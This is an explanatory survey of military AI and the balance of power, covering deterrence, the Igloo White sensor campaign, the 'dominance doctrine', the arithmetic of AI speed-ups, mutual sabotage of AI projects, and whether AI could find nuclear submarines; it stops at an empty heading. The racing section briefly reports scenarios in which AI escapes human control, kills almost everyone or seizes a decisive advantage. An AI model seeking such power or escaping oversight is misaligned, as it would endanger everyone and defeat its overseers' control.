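# Military AI and the balance of power among states

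## How military capability becomes power among states

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces and intelligence services. It includes software that picks vehicles out of drone video, guidance that keeps a missile on its target, programs that help staff officers plan, and, more recently, general models that write code and do research. The larger states now compete in all of these areas. Relations between them depend on whether a country that leads in AI gains power over the others and keeps it once they respond.

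Explaining how military capability becomes power among states requires a few terms from the study of international relations and some care about evidence. If a program beats a pilot in a simulator, that is evidence about the program, but much weaker evidence about who would win a war, and weaker still about who would be better off ten years after the war ended.

### Power, deterrence and decisive advantage

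The balance of power is the distribution among states of the means to coerce others and to resist coercion. Those means include armies, money, industry and allies. The balance shifts when one state grows stronger, and again when others combine against it. Napoleon's France beat Austria, Prussia and Russia at various times, then lost in 1813 and 1814 to a coalition that included all three and Britain.

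Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by convincing it that the likely losses outweigh the likely gains. A state can deter by denial, for example by placing enough mines and anti-ship missiles along its coast that an invasion would probably fail. It can also threaten punishment, so that even a successful invader would lose something it values more than what it won. Both methods depend on what the rival expects, so a weapon can matter a great deal even if no one ever fires it.

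Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Without it, a state has reason to fear a surprise attack and to launch early in a crisis. Submarines that carry ballistic missiles are the standard example, because an attacker would struggle to find and destroy them. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, point out that three NATO countries and Russia treat the difficulty of finding these submarines as central to their deterrent.

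A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, without unacceptable losses. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term more strictly, as enough superiority for complete world domination. Two of its points also apply to states. First, the advantage is relative to its time, and a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be of little use today. Second, domination is much harder than destruction. Russia could destroy most large American cities, but it cannot dictate American policy.

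A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across the whole economy and takes decades to yield its full benefits. Factory owners at first used electricity simply to replace their central source of mechanical power, and Pruet and colleagues suspect that users of AI may be at a similar stage. They also argue that such technologies, together with long shifts in economic strength, have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons did. The marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors fix their longitude, began as an aid to commercial navigation but soon exposed countries that had been safe from European navies. Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, however, and general technologies that left the balance unchanged are rarely listed. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, describes AI as a family of general-purpose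 technologies and expects its military effect to depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as engineering. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to other users, also matters because it determines how long the first country keeps its gain.

### Narrow military AI and frontier models

Narrow military AI does one task. To build a tank detector, engineers collect thousands of images in which people have marked the tanks, then adjust a neural network (a program with very many numerical settings) until its answers match the marks. For guidance or manoeuvre, they can instead let the network learn by trial and error, using a score to rate its attempts. Both methods require a way to measure success at the task. The resulting system may be excellent at that task but useless at any other, so a tank detector cannot plan a supply convoy.

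A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. A single model can plan, write software and do pieces of research without being rebuilt for each task. So far, these skills have tended to improve together. Pruet and colleagues infer that, if this continues, the group that crosses one important threshold first will cross many others first too. Frontier models are also harder to assess than a single-purpose system such as a tank detector. Since late 2024, developers have been able to let a model use more computation to reason before it answers, and a model that cannot do a task with little reasoning may be able to do it with a lot. A model may therefore do badly on a test only because the tester allowed it too little reasoning.

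Pruet and colleagues write that by February 2026 a single AI model could converse, translate, do useful software engineering, solve certain kinds of advanced mathematical problems and reason about strategy. They also say AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts. But they acknowledge that nobody had yet used these models' output to change the foundations of a nation's power, either because the models were not good enough or because people had not found the right methods.

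The line between narrow and general systems is blurring as general models take over specialised jobs, but the effects of narrow systems are still easier to measure. An army can count how many targets a guided drone hits. There is no comparable count for how much a frontier model speeds up a country's weapons research, and the effect may not be visible for years.

### From a test to lasting power

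Arguments about military AI often run four steps together:

1. An AI system performs well in a test.
2. A military fields it at scale, with the training, maintenance and doctrine that it needs.
3. It changes results in battle.
4. Those results produce political gains that last.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. To turn a good test into a fielded system, a military needs adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational change required to use an innovation well. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mostly on this assimilation, and compared an unready military to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Once the system is fielded, the enemy adapts to it. Even after a victory, the state must deal with occupation, cost, domestic politics and the reactions of other states.

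Deterrence is the one exception to this sequence. A state may gain politically from a weapon it has fielded but never used, or even from one that rivals only believe it has, though that gain lasts only as long as they believe it.

The American sensor campaign in Laos passed the first two steps but mostly failed at the third. By 1966, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. Troops and supplies were moving south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of jungle roads through Laos. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* explains that the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops to stop the trucks because Laos was neutral. McNamara turned to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who did studies for the Pentagon. In August 1966 they proposed an air-supported barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors.

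Igloo White, the part of the barrier that covered the trail, began operating in late 1967. Aircraft dropped acoustic sensors, which hung in trees or stuck in the ground, and seismic sensors, which picked up the vibration of people and vehicles. Their signals were too weak to reach a base, so other aircraft circled day and night and relayed them to a surveillance centre in Thailand. Two IBM computers there, the most powerful models then available, matched each signal to a map of the trail. Analysts could work out where a convoy was going from its speed and direction, and strike aircraft might arrive within five minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the network at about 20,000 sensors. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, the barrier cost about two billion dollars to set up and at least as much again to run.

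In an early combat trial, during the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, sensors meant for another part of the barrier tracked the North Vietnamese so effectively that even the Marines, who had opposed the idea, said they worked well. Senator Barry Goldwater later called sensors "one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder."

The results on the trail are harder to judge. The US Seventh Air Force claimed 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. American intelligence agencies cut the pilots' claims by 75 per cent, which would reduce the 1970–71 figure to about 5,000. Senate staff observed that the latest claim exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The sceptics may have discounted the claims too heavily. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites the Air Force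 historian Eduard Mark, who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. The published figures also do not separate the trucks that sensors found from those that gunships found by themselves.

Even on a generous count, the campaign failed in its purpose, which was to stop the flow of supplies. The North Vietnamese built a mile or two of new road a day. They drove animals up the trail to set off false alarms and hung buckets of urine in the trees to confuse the sensors that detected people by smell. In 1972 their tanks travelled the whole length of the trail undetected and entered South Vietnam. American bombing then helped to halt the invasion, but the sensors contributed little; Nalty writes that they failed utterly to locate North Vietnamese artillery that summer. He concludes that the campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy, because of jungle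 cover, the enemy's resilience and control of the tempo, the limits of the technology and poor knowledge of the trail. He also warns against drawing too broad a lesson, since a technology that fails on one battlefield may succeed on another years later.

South Vietnam, which was supposed to inherit part of the system, struggled even to field it. The first six relay aircraft had electrical faults that out-of-date wiring diagrams made worse, and the repairs took a month. The ground terminal had no computer. At the end of May 1972, when American aircraft were too busy fighting the invasion to plant new sensors, only five strings of South Vietnamese sensors were working.

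In Iraq, the United States succeeded in battle without making a lasting gain. American-led forces took Baghdad within about three weeks in 2003, but the US Army's own history of the war concludes that by 2018 "an emboldened and expansionist Iran appears to be the only victor", according to Army Times' *Army's long-awaited Iraq war study finds Iran was the only winner* (2019). In 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, which may change that judgement, and there is no agreed point at which to decide whether a political gain has lasted.

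### Three routes to changed power

Pruet and colleagues group the ways AI could alter relations between states into three routes. They drew on interviews with senior figures in American national security, including former officials and the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. All four authors work for OpenAI, which sells frontier models and stands to gain if governments come to see them as a foundation of national power. The paper also recommends that governments get better information from AI laboratories such as OpenAI. It is best read as a survey of open questions. Pruet and colleagues present it in much the same way, since they decline to predict dates or end-states.

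The first route from military capability to power is through force and deterrence. AI might lower the cost of cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or speed up the science behind weapons and sensors. In one hypothetical scenario, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so the field makes a century's progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the point otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's life.

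All of this depends on the factor of ten, which is an assumption. Those who expect science to accelerate that much point to early successes in predicting experimental results and to AI's ability to combine findings from separate fields. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI could instead slow science down, if good predictions from a wrong theory encourage researchers to keep it. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger but admit that very few measurements exist. Even after a real discovery, a state would still have to manufacture the sensors and spread them across an ocean while its rival looked for countermeasures.

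Another route is through the resources behind national power, and here the paper concentrates on compute, the computing hardware and operations used to train or run AI models. Nobody knows whether a country with ten times its adversary's compute would make discoveries decisively faster, but spending on AI is already on a military scale. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, against about $140 billion for the Pentagon's research, development and testing in 2025. Companies therefore own much of the hardware, and a government may not be able to use it quickly. The paper proposes tracking this with Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity coming online. A country with enormous commercial data centres could do worse in a crisis than a rival that has fewer machines but closer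 ties between them and its armed forces.

The danger of war along this route depends on how capability responds to extra compute. If capability rises gradually, a country that is behind loses more by attacking the leader than by waiting. If it jumps, so that a small lead quickly becomes decisive, that country has a stronger reason to attack before the jump. A country that doesn't know which case it is in may find preventive war attractive merely because a rival might be about to gain a decisive lead.

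Finally, AI may change how well states understand their rivals. It could make existing secrets harder to keep. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world or about mathematics. A model might infer a social secret from patterns in public behaviour. It might also rediscover a technological secret without theft or spying, as people have done before. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, a method of encrypting messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it private for years until others rediscovered it and described it in the open literature. At the same time, new programmes could become easier to hide, because research inside a data centre may be almost impossible to observe from outside.

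More data about a rival does not always make his intentions clearer. After North Vietnam's invasion in 1972, a member of Congress asked why the sensors had given no warning. According to Nalty, Colonel Sheridan Moran of Air Force intelligence replied that the sensors had reported unusual traffic in Laos and just north of the border, but that the size and number of the truck convoys had not revealed that North Vietnam had given up infiltration for a full-scale invasion. The OpenAI paper leaves open whether an AI system could draw the right conclusion from such data quickly and against an opponent trying to deceive it.

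## The argument that a lead in AI could become decisive

Some writers on AI think a lead in frontier models could give one state a decisive strategic advantage over every rival, not just the few years' edge that other weapons have given. They think a head start of a few years, or even months, might be enough.

The argument goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what this might mean for power. In his account, much depends on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. If it takes days or weeks, the first project to get there will probably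 be alone, because the transition will be over before a competitor a few months behind can begin it. If it takes decades, competitors have time to copy and spy. A project that gets there alone might set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can block any threat to its own supremacy.

Bostrom's "projects" could be companies or governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that he relied on a lot of speculation and noted that he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

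*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells the same story as a month-by-month scenario. A fictional American company uses its own AI to speed up its research, making it 50% faster in early 2026 and about fifty times faster in the autumn of 2027. China steals one of its models. In one ending, the two countries keep racing until AI systems escape human control and kill almost everyone. In the other, the Americans stop to rebuild a system they can control and still come out ahead. The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will.

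Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the "dominance doctrine". Its premises, in order, are roughly these:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, and AI progress speeds up.
2. The gain carries over to weapons science.
3. The leader can build the new weapons in quantity and learn to use them.
4. The weapons prevent a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.
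5. Rivals neither catch up nor intervene in time.

The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, should give the conclusion only about 17 per cent. But a lead may be able to become decisive without every premise. A cyber weapon, for instance, needs no factory, so it might not depend on the third. The fourth is a subject in itself because it depends on whether anyone can find and destroy hidden submarines and mobile missiles.

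### What a lead is worth

A short lead in AI could become a large military gap if AI speeds up research. Suppose a rival is L months behind the leader in everything, and AI makes research s times faster for whoever has it. By the time the rival reaches the leader's current position, the leader will have done another L/12 × s years of research, measured at the ordinary human pace. A six-month lead therefore amounts to 6/12 × 10 = 5 years of research with a tenfold speed-up, and one year with a twofold speed-up.

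| Lead | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 30 years | 90 years |

If the rival is behind only in AI and starts level in weapons science, the gap is smaller, because the rival's laboratories keep working in the meantime. The formula becomes L/12 × (s − 1). When s is 10, the gap shrinks only slightly, from five years to four and a half, but when s is 2, it halves from a year to six months.

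If s is constant, the gap stops growing once the rival has the same tools, however large the speed-up, because both countries then move at the same pace. Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect the gap to keep widening, and at an ever faster rate. That requires s to keep rising, so that the leader always has better AI than the follower.

Aschenbrenner (2024), in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, likens a lead of "a year or two or three" to a gap of 20 to 30 years in military technology. A three-year lead would be that large only if AI made military progress about seven to ten times faster, and a one-year lead only if AI made it 20 to 30 times faster. He forecasts a century of military progress in less than a decade, a speed-up of somewhat more than ten times, which is enough for a lead of two or three years but not for a lead of one. He adds that in a rapid intelligence explosion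 a few months might be decisive. At ten times the normal pace, three months yields only two and a half years of weapons research, so a lead that short would be decisive only if the leader's AI had become so capable that it could win almost immediately, for example by hacking, before anyone had built much.

The figure of ten is based partly on expert opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. However, these were experts on AI, and many of the delays that matter for weapons lie in other fields.

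MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar figure by counting research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The compute used in the largest AI training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, though the uncertainty range for recent years ran from 1.5 to nearly 12. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, informally estimated that improvements made after the main training added another factor of three. Together, these gains gave AI developers the equivalent of more than 30 times as much compute each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that once AI labour rivals human labour, total research effort will start growing at roughly the AI rate. This requires the supply of AI labour to keep growing quickly,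 but it does not require a runaway loop.

To illustrate tenfold faster progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. But nobody could have built the plants that made the uranium and plutonium that quickly, however fast the physicists thought. They make the same point in general terms, expecting mathematics, computer science and anything researchers can simulate to speed up most. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments would lag, and so would people and institutions.

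Aschenbrenner recognises this problem from economics, where if AI automates 70 per cent of a job, the other 30 per cent soon limits the overall speed. He applies it to AI research, but it applies at least as well to weapons. Suppose a hypothetical weapon takes ten years to go from idea to trained unit, with seven years for design and analysis and three for test firings, building the factory and training the crews. If AI makes only the design and analysis ten times faster, the programme takes 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 years. It is then 2.7 times faster overall, so a six-month lead equals about 16 months of progress at the old pace, instead of the five years it would equal if every stage were ten times faster. Even if the design and analysis took no time at all, the programme would be only 3.3 times faster. For something like a submarine force, the slow stages probably take up more than three years in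 ten.

Aschenbrenner answers that the slow part will speed up too. Once AI has solved robotics, robots can build the factories, the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, and its plants could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That may be right in the long run, but he allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead, and a country with a two-year lead has only two years before its rival starts building robots too.

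### The Gulf War of 1991

Aschenbrenner cites Iraq's defeat in 1991 as evidence that a technological gap of 20 or 30 years wins wars outright. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with at least roughly as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers would normally want three to five times the defender's numbers, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. None of this equipment was unfathomable, so he thinks a decisive advantage would not require godlike inventions.

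A paper by the historian Carter Malkasian for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies supports giving technology much of the credit. He writes that for forty years air power had never been the decisive arm, and that the precision weapons of 1991 changed that.

The best-known reply is the political scientist Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), which argues that technology alone cannot explain why the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000 in the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the attackers did not have the best equipment. The US Marines, for example, fought largely in older tanks without the army's thermal sights, and their losses were also very low.

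Biddle attributed the outcome to the combination of advanced weapons and serious Iraqi mistakes. At the battle of 73 Easting, where an American cavalry regiment broke through part of the Republican Guard, Iraqi crews had heaped loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand could not stop a shell, and it showed the Americans where to aim. The Iraqis had also failed to post proper lookouts in front, so the attack surprised them. Biddle drew on computer simulations of the battle that changed one factor at a time. American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis avoided their mistakes, and also when the simulated Americans lost key technology. On this view, the new weapons made such mistakes far more damaging than before, and would have achieved much less against a competent defender.

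David Deptula, who helped plan the air campaign, also denies that superior technology won the war by itself, according to Defense.info's *From Victory Forgotten to Lessons Unlearned*. The article says the United States has not won a comparable victory in the three and a half decades since, despite having the most technologically advanced armed forces in history.

Even if Biddle is right, an army facing weapons decades ahead of its own would probably make many mistakes, because it could not know what precautions to take. But the analogy has other problems. The coalition's advantage lay in equipment its soldiers had practised with for years, whereas L/12 × s counts years of research. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war provides no evidence about the fourth premise. And Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, although the coalition had stopped short of trying to remove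 him.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

By 2026 there was some evidence on the first premise. Aschenbrenner's version of it, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts from his estimate that algorithms become about half an order of magnitude, or three times, more efficient each year. He expected the data centres of 2027 to be able to run perhaps 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory. He cautiously estimates that this would make research ten times faster, so that ten years of algorithmic progress would take one. The speed-up would be far smaller than the increase in researchers, mainly because all the copies would have to share the same computers for their experiments. Ten years of progress would amount to five orders of magnitude, similar to the step from GPT-2, a barely coherent language model of 2019, to GPT-4 in 2023.

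Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* explains that this loop might run faster than anything in a weapons programme because better software can make AI more capable on existing hardware, without waiting for factories. Aschenbrenner says the most compelling objection he has heard comes from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already do machine-learning research but contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories, which is hard to explain if extra researchers speed things up so dramatically. A natural explanation is that the academics lack compute, but then compute may also hold back the automated researchers.

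PostTrainBench now measures one part of the loop. It gives an AI system an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and tests how much the system can improve it with further training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 per cent in September 2025, and when the test came out in March 2026 the best score was 23.2 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported 34.1 per cent for Opus 5 on its own and 44.7 per cent for Opus 5 inside Locus, a research system from the company Intology. With more compute, Locus also produced models that did better overall than the official, human-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model. Intology says the test's developers checked its results.

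That is more than a fourfold rise in under a year. But improving a small model against a fixed score is a well-defined task with quick feedback. A laboratory also has to decide which untested ideas deserve months on its largest computers, and the benchmark does not measure that skill.

A rising score also does not show whether AI's contribution to AI research is enough to keep progress accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains when it would be. Suppose AI becomes 1 per cent better. That increases research output by some percentage, and the extra research improves AI by some further percentage. Economists call the ratio of each percentage change to the one that caused it an elasticity, and the product of the elasticities around this loop determines whether progress accelerates. In the simplest case, if the product is 0.5,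 the first 1 per cent leads to another half per cent, then a quarter, and the total levels off at 2 per cent. If the product is above one, each round adds more than the last, and progress accelerates without outside help. Real research has several such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues model how they combine. By their back-of-the-envelope calculation, the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but they seem to be getting stronger.

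They also allow that AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at most other valuable work. This would undermine the second premise even if the first were true. For example, a country whose AI was very good at training models would gain little militarily if that AI were no better at designing sonar.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into further progress with how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above one, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. In this model, a developer can cross that threshold before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, for instance because companies are spending more on hardware. So neither the fast progress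 of the past two years nor a slow year would be enough to tell whether a self-amplifying loop exists.

The philosopher Toby Ord adds, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability approaches infinity by a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. He also finds an important class of growth that is faster than exponential but has no such end point. He stresses the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. This affects the value of a lead, because a country six months ahead is one generation ahead if each generation of AI takes six months, but 26 generations ahead if each takes a week.

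Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the dynamic may have already begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. That seems a fair description of the laboratories, but they are still a long way from a tenfold speed-up in AI research, and a tenfold speed-up in weapons science is further off. If research went twice as fast, a six-month lead would equal a one-year lead at the old pace, and states have often lived with rivals whose weapons were a year ahead of theirs.

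### Catching up and sabotage

The fifth premise is that rivals neither catch up nor intervene. Aschenbrenner himself doubts the first half. He thought security at American laboratories in 2024 was so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms, whose essentials someone could explain in a one-hour call. He thought China might even steal a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion, moving faster because it was less cautious. He uses this to argue for locking down the laboratories, but it is also a reason to doubt that a lead would last. Rendall and colleagues cite several writers who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

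Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. It would first threaten to sabotage the rival's project, then carry out the threat if necessary. Sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If each side expects sabotage, neither makes an open bid for dominance.

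MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act preemptively, against something that may look like ordinary commercial research. There is no obvious red line for when to strike, so a state could attack a company that is only training a chatbot, or wait until a strike achieves nothing. The reproduction-number model implies that developers can reach self-amplifying progress before anyone sees an acceleration. If so, a red line drawn at a visible level of capability might be in the wrong place.

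Even if the line is clear, it is hard to detect when a state crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on countries being able to watch each other's progress, which is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Little of the research inside a data centre is visible from outside, so a state might miss a rival's real bid for a decisive lead or attack in response to an imagined one.

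A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't believable, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues have related doubts. Cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would at least make them slower to attack. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. They worry especially about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

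In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such critics that states will probably make these threats whether or not anyone recommends it, so the task is to find measures that stabilise the situation. They have a point. The objections show that sabotage might fail, but a government that expects to lose everything may try it even if the odds are poor. Aschenbrenner also writes that each side would have a strong incentive to disable the other's computing clusters before it was too late. The fifth premise is doubtful either way. If sabotage works, there is no decisive advantage, and if it fails, the leader may have to fight a nuclear-armed rival before its new weapons are ready.

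### Does racing make things worse?

Many people who take the argument seriously conclude that their own country must gain a decisive lead first. Rendall and colleagues think a race would be dangerous for three reasons. The country that starts it may lose. The race may cause a war by making both sides unsure of the balance of power and afraid that it is about to shift. And developers under pressure to be first may skimp on safety and lose control of the AI, which would then hold the decisive advantage instead of any state. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Proponents of the dominance doctrine generally assume that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. This assumption, more than any disagreement about speed, separates them from those who expect superintelligence to end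 in human extinction.

Aschenbrenner shares some of these fears. He most wants to avoid a neck-and-neck race, and his solution is for the United States and its allies to have a lead of about two years. They could then pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that their systems were safe, and still be ahead. With a two-month lead, the same pause would put them four months behind. The temptation to skip it would be strong, because if research were moving ten times faster, a six-month pause would mean giving up the equivalent of five years of research.

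Both sides agree that a close race is dangerous, but they disagree about how to avoid one. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful while the race is close, because a country could secretly break it and gain a decisive lead within months. He wants the United States to get well ahead before offering China a deal. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, and that an American dash for it could provoke the competition Americans fear. They want the United States to work on AI safety, alone and with others. Their case is weaker if China is already racing in secret, or would start racing whatever the United States did. Aschenbrenner's case is weaker if the speed-up is small, because a country that broke a treaty would then gain little and the others would have time to respond.

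## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

An AI lead would be decisive only if the leader's new weapons could stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. Of the five premises behind the dominance doctrine, this is probably the hardest to meet. Greater wealth and better conventional forces are not enough. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet American presidents cannot dictate to either rival on matters it considers vital.

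Those comparisons come from Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official. They argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, and made the case at length in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The political scientists Lieber and Press are more pessimistic in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They think technology is steadily making it easier to carry out counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy an enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear weapons, before they are used.

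To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its weapons. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, explains that nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, hard to intercept, and so destructive that missing even a few could be catastrophic. Strategists call destroying a whole arsenal in one attack a "splendid first strike". An attacker could destroy slightly fewer weapons and still succeed if it also cut the rival's leaders off from their forces or shot down the surviving missiles. The targets vary by country. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, while Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places.

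### Submarines at sea

Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar is of little use for finding a submerged submarine, and searchers mostly have to listen. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet, and the ocean so noisy, that submarines sometimes collide with one another. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles.

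AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues. A program might pick out a faint noise in sonar recordings and compare it with magnetometer readings, which register how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and with radar satellite images, which can sometimes show a slight wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined most of these ideas, including quantum sensors and sensors in space. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that navies can use the same sensors and drones to protect their submarines from pursuers. This especially helps Russia and China, because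 their submarines generally stay close to home.

Other studies expect more from efforts to detect submarines. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), which reports an Australian study looking thirty years ahead, judged that missile submarines would probably lose their current advantages. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines large constellations of satellites, some with radar and others with lidar, which measures depth with pulses of laser light. He writes that in clear weather lidar can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. This seems to conflict with Sanchez's finding on space-based sensors. Pimpale also accepts that satellites would only glimpse submarines, so drones would have to follow them. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based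 Deterrent* calls real-time data transmission from deep water a distant aspiration. A drone could surface to report, but by then its information would be out of date.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. Soviet boats of the 1960s to 1980s were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Lieber and Press write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of their argument, that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy replies that even then the Americans could not have disarmed the Soviet Union in a first strike, because they would also have needed to destroy all its nuclear forces on land.

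Forecasts for the coming decades are less useful if AI compresses decades of research into a few years. To illustrate this, Pruet and colleagues imagine undersea sensing advancing ten times faster from 2030. Even a twofold speed-up from that date would matter for a submarine that entered service in 2040 and was meant to last until about 2080. Advances in sensing otherwise expected by 2080 would arrive by 2055, when the submarine was only fifteen years old. Its owners could add decoys or change its patrol areas, perhaps with AI's help, but they could not easily replace the hull or the reactor.

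The most concrete possibility that Pruet and colleagues describe is a better magnetic sensor. Superconducting sensors are exceptionally sensitive to the magnetic effect of a submarine's metal hull, but they work only at very low temperatures, which makes them awkward to deploy at sea. AI shows some promise in finding materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Even a very good sensor would have a limited range, because the disturbance from a hull fades with roughly the cube of distance. A sensor a thousand times more sensitive would work only about ten times further away, and natural magnetic noise would reduce even that.

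### Mobile launchers and silos

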